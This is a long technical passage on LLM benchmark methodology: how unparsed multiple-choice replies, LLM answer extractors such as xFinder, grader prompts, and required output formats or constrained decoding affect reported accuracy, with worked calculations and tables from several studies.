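Once an evaluator has fixed what can be fixed, some replies will still be unreadable. Let $r$ be the share of all questions on which the program reads a correct answer, $u$ the share with no readable answer and $k$ the number of options. The evaluator can count the unreadable replies as wrong, drop them or give them the credit that a blind guess would earn:

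$$\text{wrong: } r \qquad \text{dropped: } \frac{r}{1-u} \qquad \text{guess: } r + \frac{u}{k}$$

Let $r$ be the share of replies in which the program reads a correct answer, and $u$ the share in which it reads no answer. The true score, which counts what the unreadable replies meant, must lie between $r$ and $r + u$. Suppose that on a four-option test the program reads a correct answer in 70% of model X's replies and no answer in 2%, and that for model Y it reads a correct answer in 66% and no answer in 12%. Model X's true score is then between 70% and 72%, and model Y's is between 66% and 78%.

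| Treatment of unreadable replies | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70.0% | 66.0% | X |
| Credit a guess | 70.5% | 69.0% | X |
| Drop | 71.4% | 75.0% | Y |
| Possible range | 70–72% | 66–78% | Unclear |

X is certain to lead only if its lowest possible score is above Y's highest. X's lowest is 70 and Y's highest is 78, so the evaluator needs to look at Y's unreadable replies. On GPQA Diamond, 12% is about 24 replies, which one person could read in an afternoon.

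Dropping replies in which the parser finds no answer assumes that the model would have got them right as often as the others. That is unlikely if such replies are more common on hard questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that the parser found no answer in 0.1% of Apertus 70B's replies on ARC-Challenge, 2.6% on MMLU and 21.2% on GPQA. For Gemma-3 27B the figures were 0.0%, 0.1% and 3.6%. In Jo and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B was right on 54% of the unfinished MMLU replies in which the parser found an answer, compared with 82% overall.

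The choice of rule can make a large difference in practice. Kim and Jung excluded incomplete replies from their accuracy figures but counted complete replies without a valid label as wrong. Their published rates make it possible to calculate the alternatives:

| Treatment | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all failures as wrong | 86.3% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Drop incomplete replies only (as published) | 91.4% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
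| Drop all failures | 98.0% | 95.5% | 97.8% |

Qwen3-8B gave incomplete responses to 5.6% of the questions and no valid label on another 6.4%. Depending on how these cases are treated, it scores either far below GPT-4.1-mini or slightly above GPT-5-mini.

The effect can reverse when a test reports error rates instead of accuracy. On SCOPEBENCH, Liang and colleagues counted unreadable replies in the total but not as errors, so a refusal lowered a model's error rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a wrong country on 12.0% of the country-specific norms, the lowest rate of the 21 models. If its refusals were spread evenly over the questions, the rate among its readable replies would be 14.1%, above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12.9%. Liang and colleagues recognised a similar problem in another task, where refusals made Haiku look like the safest model, and excluded Haiku from that comparison.

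Retrying is fair when a request fails for technical reasons. Artificial Analysis repeats such requests up to 30 times, manually reviews any that still fail, and doesn't publish results that persistent failures have affected. Retrying an unreadable reply is more questionable, because a model that gets stuck in a loop then gets a second attempt at the question, while a model that gives a wrong answer does not.

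Crediting a guess rarely makes sense for a chat model, because it rewards refusals.

For most tests, the best main score counts the remaining failures as wrong, because a user who gets no answer has not been helped. The evaluator should publish the parse rate next to it so readers can calculate the range of possible scores. With a parse rate of 98%, the unreadable replies could add at most two percentage points to the score, but at 88% they could add up to twelve.

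### Scores below chance

A score well below the guessing rate can mean that the program failed to read many of the replies. If a model does at least as well as chance $c$ on its readable replies but scores only $s$ overall, the unreadable share must be at least $1 - s/c$. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% when Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, where the guessing rate is 25%, which gives an unreadable share of at least 40%. For open-mistral-7b, the share is at least 48%.

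A score above chance doesn't show that the parser is working, however. In the CT-scan test by Trinh and colleagues, GLM-4.1V-9B scored 28.1% on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%. This may not mean the model knows little about the subject, because the parser could read only 50.3% of its replies, and 56% of those were correct. Depending on how many of the unread replies were correct, its true score could be anywhere from 28% to 78%, a range that includes the best model's score of 62.4%. Trinh and colleagues blame deviations from the required format, though their limit of 1,024 tokens may also have cut off some replies.

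HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, scored 1.7% in the same test. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial understanding of medical images, although they warn in their appendix that low parse rates distort comparisons of accuracy. Their parser could extract an answer from only 16.0% of this model's replies, so poor understanding can't be the whole explanation. Formatting can't be either, because only about 10% of the extracted answers were correct, and guessing would have got about 25%. Someone would have to read the replies to find the cause.

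### Checking the parser by hand

The range from $r$ to $r + u$ assumes that the program reads all the other replies correctly. To check this, an evaluator can compare a sample of extracted labels with the replies. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) did this for 100 random replies from each model. It counted an extraction as successful if the program returned the option that the model had chosen, or returned nothing when the model had refused. The success rate was at least 98% for every model. Two errors in 100 replies are still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, so an evaluator needs a larger sample to separate models that are one point apart.

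Checking a random sample of replies wastes effort on easy cases. Recording which pattern produced each label, as Marks and Vollberg did for some of their experiments, lets a checker focus on the replies that reached the later, looser patterns. *ABCD* (2026) also reports how often each of its four patterns produced the answer on MMLU-Pro and how often all four failed. A manual check showed that most failures came from formatting problems such as missing spaces.

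All of these checks require the evaluator to keep every reply, including the unreadable ones. Marks and Vollberg required at least 80% of each model's expected replies to be readable, but they stored only the replies that yielded a value. Their main data lack 72 entries because of parsing failures or failed requests, and nobody can reread those replies to find out why. Epoch AI publishes complete logs for GPQA Diamond, with every reply and how the program scored it, so outsiders can find parsing errors.

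## Can a second language model read the answers more reliably?

A second language model usually reads free-form replies more accurately than regular expressions do. If it also sees the list of options, it can match "Both ends count, so the answer is 76" to option D, which a regular expression that looks for letters can't do. But it also makes mistakes, and some of them raise scores.

### Extractors and graders

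A second model can act as an extractor, which identifies the option a reply chose, or as a grader, which also uses the answer key to decide whether the reply is correct. *AgentInstruct* (2024), a study of synthetic training data, used GPT-4 in both roles. For multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 returned only the option's letter, and the researchers compared it with the key. For mathematics problems, GPT-4 also received the key and graded the answers itself.

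On a multiple-choice test, the second model only needs to extract the chosen letter, because a simple program can compare that letter with the answer key. Withholding the key from the model also removes a source of error, since a model that has been told the correct answer is D may interpret a vague reply as D.

Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, print a complete extractor prompt. The extractor sees the question, the four options and the reply. The prompt tells it not to solve the question or judge the answer. If the reply corrects itself, the extractor must take the corrected answer, so "Answer: C" followed by "Wait, it must be D" counts as D. The extractor gives a short reason and then returns a letter, `MULTIPLE_ANSWERS` or `NO_ANSWER`. For a reply $r$ to a question with $m$ options, the output of extractor $J$ is

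$$\hat{y} = J(r) \in \{1, \dots, m\} \cup \{\text{NoAns}, \text{Multi}\}$$

The last two outputs matter because some replies don't choose an option. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies on a four-option test name no option, but the extractor must return a letter anyway. If the extractor guessed at random, it would add 2.5 points to the model's score. If it solved the questions itself and got 70% right, it would add 7 points, even though the tested model answered none of those questions.

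### How xFinder learned to extract answers

xFinder is a family of small models trained only to extract answers. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, made 19 versions with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. (This is not the group that compared answer orders in diffusion models.) The training set had 26,900 examples, made from ten models' replies to eight tasks. The prompts varied: some had solved examples, some asked for step-by-step reasoning and some required a closing phrase. GPT-4 labelled each reply twice, using different prompts, and people relabelled every mathematics reply and every reply on which the two labels differed. The researchers also added or removed options in half of the lettered questions, so that xFinder would not depend on a fixed number of them.

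They then tested xFinder on 4,482 replies to 11 new tasks. The table shows the results for lettered options, judged against human labels. The first three rows are the regular expressions in shared evaluation software.

| Method | Correct extraction | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval | 59.5% | 78.4% |
| EleutherAI's Harness | 65.9% | 81.2% |
| OpenCompass | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 90.2% |
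| xFinder-Qwen (0.5 billion) | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion) | 95.5% | 97.5% |

Verdicts are right more often than extractions because some extraction errors don't change the verdict. If the correct answer is D, a program that misreads B as C still rightly awards no point.

The comparison favours xFinder. It was trained on labels that followed the same conventions as the test labels, and GPT-4 had not learned those conventions. The test prompts also did not require a closing phrase, which makes answers hard to extract with regular expressions. On an easier test set whose prompts did require the phrase, the Harness extracted 85.0% of the lettered answers correctly.

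Still, the choice of patterns mattered. With the same prompts and settings, InternLM2-1.8B-Chat ranked first of ten models on a common-sense test under UltraEval's patterns and fifth under OpenCompass's. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored 2.2% with UltraEval's patterns, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 80.3% with the Harness's. The extractor xFinder gave it 80.2%, so the best patterns did as well as xFinder.

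The smallest xFinder processed 200 lettered replies in about 10 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, a full MMLU-Pro run would take about ten minutes. Using GPT-4 instead cost $1.34 for 200 replies at the time, or about $80 for the full run.

### A test against human readers

Molfese and colleagues also tested xFinder against the human readings they collected in March 2025. Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection from MMLU, under four prompts. Four doctoral students read 1,000 of the replies, 250 for each prompt, and recorded either the option chosen or "no valid answer". They did not see the correct answers or the models' names. All four read the same 200 replies so that their agreement could be measured.

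The table gives agreement with the human readings as Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect:

| Method | No format instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Format instruction | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Label probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
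| Other human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

xFinder did better than the regular expressions on the freer replies, by 4 to 6 points, but by only half a point when the prompt specified a format. The prompt mattered more than the method: regular expressions with a format instruction (97.9) beat xFinder without one (95.8).

Molfese and colleagues discuss the step-by-step reasoning prompt as if it left the format open, but the version they print asks for the answer "exactly as 'Answer: [label]'". The low agreement in the step-by-step column therefore has other causes. One is that the researchers stopped every reply at 512 tokens. The human readers found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 step-by-step replies, compared with 5 of 250 for the short replies with a format instruction. Of the 29, ten had hit the limit, eleven contained conflicting answers, seven were irrelevant or named an option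 that didn't exist, and one was a refusal.

The extraction method also affected whether reasoning seemed to help. Averaging the published MMLU-Redux scores of the eight models gives:

| Prompt | Regular expressions | xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Format instruction | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| No format instruction | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Five solved examples | 60.3% | 60.7% |

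Models appear to score no higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a short formatted answer when regular expressions extract their answers, but they score 2.4 points higher when xFinder does. The difference is clearest for Llama-2-7B. Switching to step-by-step reasoning lowered its score from 43.1% to 37.7% with regular expressions but raised it from 43.3% to 43.7% with xFinder.

The gain from letting models write freely also depended on the subject. When xFinder extracted the answers, dropping the format instruction raised accuracy by 2.5 points on science, technology and mathematics questions, compared with 1.7 points across all subjects. Accuracy on the humanities questions, which depend more on recall, was similar with and without the instruction. Judging from the published scores, step-by-step reasoning gained an average of 3.2 points over the short format on ARC-Challenge.

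### Choices that the model never made

Molfese and colleagues looked at the replies on which xFinder and the human readers disagreed. In most of them, xFinder had returned a letter where the readers had recorded no valid answer. The replies followed two patterns:

- **Inconsistent reasoning.** Asked where most Venus figurines come from, a model argued for Europe (option A) and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa".
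- **Multiple answers.** Asked which of four statements about a function was true, a model went through them in turn and declared each one the correct answer. xFinder recorded A.

To measure the problem, the researchers used 2,000 such replies. Gemini 1.5 Flash made half of them inconsistent by swapping the final answer of a real reply, and wrote the other half to argue for several options. People checked the results. The right output was always "no valid answer". xFinder-Llama gave it for 1.9% of the inconsistent replies and 10.9% of those with multiple answers, and xFinder-Qwen for 0.6% and 0.9%.

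Under the reasonable rule that the last explicit answer counts, xFinder handled the 1.9% correctly. A reply that ends with "Answer: B. Africa" gives B as its final answer, even if the reasoning before it is poor. A user would take it as B, and a regular expression would also return B. The 10.9% is harder to defend, because those replies endorse several options without settling on one.

A further experiment checked whether xFinder solves questions itself. The researchers fed it artificial replies that listed all the options and chose none. One type added that there was a correct option and that it was "quite straightforward to identify". Another just wrote "The correct option is:" before the full list. These are the results on MMLU-Redux:

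| Artificial reply | xFinder-Llama: returned a letter | Of these, correct | xFinder-Qwen: returned a letter | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Straightforward to identify" | 58.9% | 68.2% | 45.7% | 29.3% |
| "The correct option is:" and the list | 15.3% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 23.1% |

Molfese and colleagues conclude that xFinder-Llama and xFinder-Qwen both tend to solve the questions themselves. That fits xFinder-Llama, whose letters were right about as often as Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to the same questions (67% to 72%), but not xFinder-Qwen, whose letters were right about as often as blind guesses. Mistakes by xFinder-Llama, the larger extractor, are therefore worse for the evaluator because they tend to turn missing answers into correct ones.

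The effect on a score is simple to calculate. If a share $u$ of replies makes no choice, the extractor returns a letter for a share $h$ of those, and a share $p$ of the letters matches the key, the score rises by

$$\Delta = u \cdot h \cdot p$$

For step-by-step replies, $u$ was 29/250, or 0.116. If xFinder-Llama treated these replies like the first artificial type, the score would rise by 0.116 × 0.589 × 0.682, or about 4.7 points. With the format instruction, $u$ was 0.02 and the score would rise by 0.8 points. These figures are rough because real replies differ from the artificial ones, but they are large enough that the extractor could account for some or all of the 2.4 points gained from step-by-step reasoning.

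Molfese and colleagues' evidence suggests that xFinder overstates the models' accuracy on science questions, although they say the true accuracy may be even higher than xFinder's figures. If xFinder's main error is to give letters to replies that have no answer, correcting that error can only lower the scores.

### Rules first, then a model

An evaluator can combine the two methods by running regular expressions first and sending a language model only the replies they don't match. Artificial Analysis did this for the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, using a script to compare the answers and a language model as a backup. This costs little because the model processes few replies, which also limits how often it can produce an answer that isn't in the reply.

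Combining a pattern with a second model works only if the pattern is strict. If a loose pattern returns the wrong letter, the reply never reaches the second model. This would have been a serious weakness in the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, where nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's loss came from text that the parser extracted wrongly. A safer first step accepts only a final line in exactly the required form and passes every other reply to the second model. Answer Regeneration could also serve as the second step.

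Vitabile and colleagues instead sent every reply to an extractor. They were testing training data on models with 1.7 billion parameters, which often didn't follow a format. Besides accuracy, they report the valid-answer rate, a parse rate that counts the replies in which the extractor finds exactly one choice. To find out how much this rate depends on the extractor, they ran the stored replies of two models through three different extractors. One model was trained on an older synthetic collection, Cosmopedia-v2, and the other on part of their new collection. Each cell gives accuracy on the science and technology subjects of MMLU, then the valid-answer rate.

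| Training data | CompassJudger-2-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia-v2 | 15.2% / 62.5% | 16.0% / 73.9% | 16.3% / 72.5% |
| Part of QVAC Genesis III | 30.3% / 99.5% | 29.7% / 98.1% | 30.2% / 99.3% |

Changing the extractor moved accuracy by about one point at most, but it moved the older collection's valid-answer rate by eleven points. The extractors differed on which messy replies contained a choice, and few of those replies were correct. Reports of a valid-answer rate should therefore always name the extractor.

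The rate also changes how to interpret the 15-point lead of the model trained on the new data. Among replies that CompassJudger could read, that model was right 30.4% of the time and the older model 24.3%, a gap of 6 points. So more than half of the lead came from replies in which the older model gave no clear answer, and on the rest the older model did no better than guessing.

### The grader for Humanity's Last Exam

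The short-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam need a grader that can judge answers as well as extract them. Phan and colleagues supply a grading prompt, which Artificial Analysis uses unchanged. The grader receives the question, the reply and the correct answer. It writes down the final answer it found, or "None", explains whether this matches the correct answer, gives a verdict of yes or no, and copies the confidence stated in the reply. The grader must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. It can allow a small margin of error for numbers, but must answer no if there is any ambiguity.

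If a reply states no confidence, the grader records 100. This affects calibration because wrong answers with no stated confidence count as completely certain, so a model that omits its confidence can look more overconfident than it is.

Evaluators replace graders as better models appear or old ones are retired. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Luna would replace GPT-4o as the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, and would also replace two other models that graded two other tests. It chose Luna for its agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point. Scores rose slightly on the whole, and Muse Spark 1.2 gained the most, at 2.7 points.

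These figures can't show how much the exam's own scores changed, because three graders changed at once, along with the software for a fourth test, and the index averages over many benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam had a weight of 10% in the version released the following month, and at that weight a ten-point change on the exam would move the index by one point. Artificial Analysis applied the change to all its published scores, which keeps its own ranking consistent, but a difference between an exam score from July and one from September may come from the change of grader. OpenAI similarly warns that older scores on its safety tests are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because graders and other details change.

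Rewording the grader's instructions can also change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models 880 items to judge, each under two instructions that asked for the same thing. One pair asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". The models sometimes disagree with themselves even when the instruction stays the same, so the researchers subtracted this noise:

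$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

Here $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which a model gave the same verdict under both wordings, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share on which it gave the same verdict when given the same wording twice. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they judged facts. It lowered agreement by 4.5 points when models chose which of two replies people preferred, and by 3.4 points when they chose which of two passages was more relevant. After the researchers allowed for similarities among models from the same developer, only the results for coherence and facts clearly exceeded their two-point threshold.

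Extracting the letter from "I choose D" takes less judgement than rating a summary, so the prompt's wording probably matters less for extraction. Even so, an evaluator should choose the prompt and exact model version before the test, and rescore all stored replies if either changes.

### Choosing a method and checking it

Regular expressions are enough to extract the answers when the prompt specifies a final answer line and the models comply. A second model then adds little and could introduce errors. The test also becomes harder to repeat once the second model's developer withdraws it.

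An extractor is worth using when many replies are free-form. This is common with small or older models, stored replies to prompts that had no format instruction, and models that tend to write out the option's text instead of its letter. Short-answer questions usually need a grader, because two correct answers can differ in wording.

Either method needs a check against human readers, and a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) compared a grader's scores with a person's on 60 replies, spread evenly over three kinds of question, and they agreed on 59 (98.3%). With one error in 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (2025) checked 250 scores and found two errors, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ checked replies contain no errors, the error rate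 could still be as high as about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 replies with no errors.

Whether the errors raise or lower scores also matters. In *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, both errors gave full credit for a wrong answer, in one case accepting "subculture" where the correct answer was "counterculture". Evaluators should count undeserved points and missed points separately for each model, because errors that favour one model over another can change the ranking.

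A good way to choose the sample is to run both a strict parser and an extractor on all the replies and check more heavily where they differ. Suppose they agree on 95% of replies, and a person finds one error among 200 of these. On the other 5%, the person finds that the extractor was wrong in 20 of 100. The extractor's overall error rate is then

$$0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{200} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{20}{100} \approx 1.5\%$$

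A random sample of 300 replies would contain only about 15 disagreements, too few to say much about them. The human readers should work as they did for Molfese and colleagues, without seeing the answer key or the model's name and with "no valid answer" as an option. Two people should read some of the same replies, since no program can be expected to match human readings more closely than people match one another. The sample should also include refusals and replies cut off at the token limit, where an extractor has the most opportunity to supply an answer that the reply doesn't contain.

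## Does a required format make models answer worse?

Extraction errors change a model's score without changing its reply, but a required format can change the reply itself. For example, a model might choose D when it answers in ordinary prose but C when it has to write JSON.

Telling a model to use a format may make its answers worse because it reasons less, or differently, as it tries to comply. Constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format, may also make them worse. An evaluator can give the instruction without blocking any tokens, as Artificial Analysis does with its answer line. But some early experiments changed both at once, which started an argument about which one is responsible.

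### How constrained decoding works

Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows at that point. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability of token $t$ after the text $x$, and $V$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$p_C(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[t \in V]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x)$$

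Suppose a model has reasoned about the list from 25 to 100 and has just written "Answer:". It gives the correct label, D, a probability of 0.45. C gets 0.30, A and B get 0.05 each, and the remaining 0.15 goes to tokens that aren't labels, such as "The". Masking removes the 0.15, so $Z$ is 0.85. The probability of D rises to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, and that of C rises to about 0.35. Every label's probability grows by the same factor, so D is still the most likely.

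The result is very different if the mask applies from the first token of the reply. A model that would have begun with "The" and reasoned for a paragraph must instead name a letter immediately. This amounts to label scoring and has all the same problems for chat models.

Masking also acts on only one token at a time. Suppose the format requires a letter and a closing bracket, and the model's first token is "A" with probability 0.5 and "D" with probability 0.4. The "A" usually starts a sentence such as "A careful count gives 76", so a bracket follows it only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for "D". Without masking, the model would write "D)" more often than "A)" (36% versus 5%), but masking makes "A)" the more likely answer.

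| Method | Probability of "A)" | Probability of "D)" |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Masking one token at a time | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Rescaling whole replies | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Masking allows either letter at the first step and then forces a bracket after the one the model wrote, so a harmless "A" becomes a wrong answer. Rescaling the probabilities of complete replies would avoid this, but *The Format Tax* explains that exact rescaling is impractical, and researchers have developed several approximations.

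Some companies offer constrained decoding to developers. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model's output match a schema the developer supplies. The schema lists the fields that a JSON reply must contain and what may go in them. An older option, JSON mode, aims for valid JSON but doesn't guarantee particular fields.

### The dispute of 2024

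Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely* that format restrictions damage reasoning. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks. The first, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. In the second, Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In the third, Shuffled Objects, the model reads a series of swaps and chooses the final arrangement from lettered options.

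They compared free text with instructions to use JSON or two similar formats, and also tried JSON mode. They used nine versions of the prompts and averaged the results. On GSM8K, the instruction to use JSON cost some models a great deal and others almost nothing:

| Model | Free text | JSON instruction | JSON replies that couldn't be parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
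| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses. That fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, but not Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3-8B. Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point loss is close to its share of broken replies, and Llama-3-8B lost 26 points with 23% of its replies broken, so malformed JSON could account for most of both losses. Scores also rose when Tam and colleagues had a model repair the broken replies.

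JSON mode produced the largest drops. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 56.7% to 1.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 65.4% to 0.7%. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell because all its replies in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field.

On classification tasks, required formats often helped. One such task, DDXPlus, asks for a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. Gemini scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% with a JSON instruction and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode may have helped by narrowing the possible answers. DDXPlus is closer to a multiple-choice test than GSM8K is, although the model has to write the name of a disease instead of a letter.

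In November 2024, the company .txt published *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal by Will Kurt. The company sells software for structured generation, so it had a commercial reason to dispute the findings, but Kurt worked from the replies that Tam and colleagues had released. He raises five objections, some stronger than others.

The best two of the five objections concern the prompts. Kurt found a JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B that told the model "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or describe the fields. A low score with that prompt is weak evidence about the effect of JSON. The objection is weaker for the ordinary JSON instruction, because the prompts that Tam and colleagues print for it describe both fields and ask for step-by-step reasoning, much as the free-text prompts do.

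Kurt also objects that JSON mode isn't the same as constrained decoding. This is right, and Tam and colleagues had only assumed that the two work alike. They later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's enforced schemas:

| Task | Free text | JSON instruction | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
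| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema, the strictest of the four, beat the JSON instruction on all three tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Tam and colleagues' view that stricter formats generally do more harm. Free text still did best on two of the tasks.

Another objection is that the second language model Tam and colleagues used to extract answers wasn't the "perfect text parser" they called it. Kurt wrote a few patterns that recovered more correct answers from one set of stored free-text replies (61%, against 57%). But this can't explain the losses, because if the parser missed correct answers in free text, the true gap between free text and JSON was wider than reported. The remaining objection, that formats helped on classification, is accurate, but Tam and colleagues had reported this themselves.

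Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks with Llama-3-8B. On Last Letter, a better JSON prompt scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. The difference is about six of the 150 questions, and the constraint also gave the model a hint by allowing only answers of four capital letters. More importantly, both scores come from a JSON prompt, so they show the effect of constrained decoding, not of asking for JSON. Kurt's free-text prompt scored 66%, but it included a solved example. On the discussion page for *Let Me Speak Freely*, Tam and colleagues replied that Llama-3-8B had scored 78% on the task with a free-text prompt and no example, one point above Kurt's best result.

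The best free-text prompt and the best JSON prompt were therefore about level on this model and task, which is a much smaller effect than the original figures implied. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found something similar on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google's software was sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the answer field "solution" and reran the tests without solved examples:

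| Task | Free text | Schema in the prompt | Enforced schema | JSON mode in Tam and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 47.8% |
| Last Letter | 82.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 0.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 97.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% | – |

Most of the large losses disappeared when the reasoning came before the answer. On Shuffled Objects, however, the enforced schema still lowered the score by 11 points. Masking may have caused that loss, but the prompt in that condition also left out the schema, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

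### Ten models and four formats

*The Format Tax*, from April 2026, was designed to separate the two causes. The "tax" is the accuracy a model loses when it has to use a format. The paper covers six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four closed models, available only through their developers' interfaces. The formats were JSON, XML (which puts each part between named tags), Markdown (which uses symbols such as # for headings) and LaTeX (a typesetting language). The reasoning tests were 500 competition mathematics problems, 500 logic puzzles with lettered options, and GPQA Diamond.

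Each model answered in free text and in each format. The prompts for the formats gave the exact rules, two solved examples, or both. The researchers ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding, so any drop in accuracy that appeared without it must come from the prompt. They gave credit for any correct answer they could find, even if the reply broke the format, so a missing bracket didn't count as bad reasoning.

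Averaged over the six open models and the three tests, with hidden reasoning turned off, the results were:

| Condition | Replies in valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format instruction | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format instruction and masking | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The instruction lowered scores by 4.2 points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. With the fullest prompt, 39 of the 72 combinations of model, test and format showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was present even without the mask. Most of the loss remained even when the prompt included both the rules and the examples.

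Models probably answer worse in a required format partly because they write less. In about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, the formatted reply was shorter than the free one 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text were wrong in a required format. That share was lowest when the two replies were about the same length and passed 40% when the lengths differed most. The study used a temperature of 1 and took one reply per question, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt.

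The most effective remedy was to let the model reason first and format afterwards. In the two-step version, the model answers in free text without being told about any format, then converts its answer in response to a second request. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two. Turning on the model's hidden reasoning also helped, improving 43 combinations and worsening 11, although the format instruction was in the prompt from the start. On the mathematics problems, hidden reasoning removed nearly all of the loss for most models.

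The study also tested writing. Asking for LaTeX lowered the judged quality of the text by about 5 to 16 points, and removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference. Hidden reasoning didn't help there, but the two-step version recovered part of the loss.

### The results on GPQA

Of these tests, GPQA Diamond is the most like an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows each model's accuracy in free text and the change when the model had to reply in JSON, averaged over the three prompts.

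| Model | Free text | JSON instruction | JSON instruction and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.7% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | +1.2 | −2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 53.9% | −14.1 | −14.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 53.7% | −4.7 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.0% | −7.1 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0% | −4.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 43.3% | −8.4 | −10.8 |
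| Qwen3-8B | 40.6% | −7.6 | −10.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 22.9% | +0.3 | +5.1 |

Five of the six open models lost accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost 7.1 points from the instruction alone and only 0.3 more from the mask. SmolLM3-3B gained, but it started below the 25% expected from guessing, so limiting it to valid answers could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Across the six open models, four formats and two conditions, only 7 of 48 changes on GPQA were statistically significant, and six of those were losses. On the mathematics problems, 41 of 48 were significant. The format may still have had an effect in the other GPQA comparisons, because a loss of 7 points on this test is only about 14 questions, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

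Whether 14 questions are enough depends on how many answers changed. The study used McNemar's test, which ignores every question that a model got right both times or wrong both times. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, the test computes

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and calls the result significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. If 26 answers got worse and 12 got better, the value is 14²/38, or about 5.2, which is significant. If 40 got worse and 26 got better, the net loss is the same 14 questions but the value is about 3.0, which isn't. At a temperature of 1, many answers change by chance in both directions, so a real loss of this size can easily go undetected on GPQA. The losses from JSON are also similar across several open models, which would be an odd coincidence if they were all noise.

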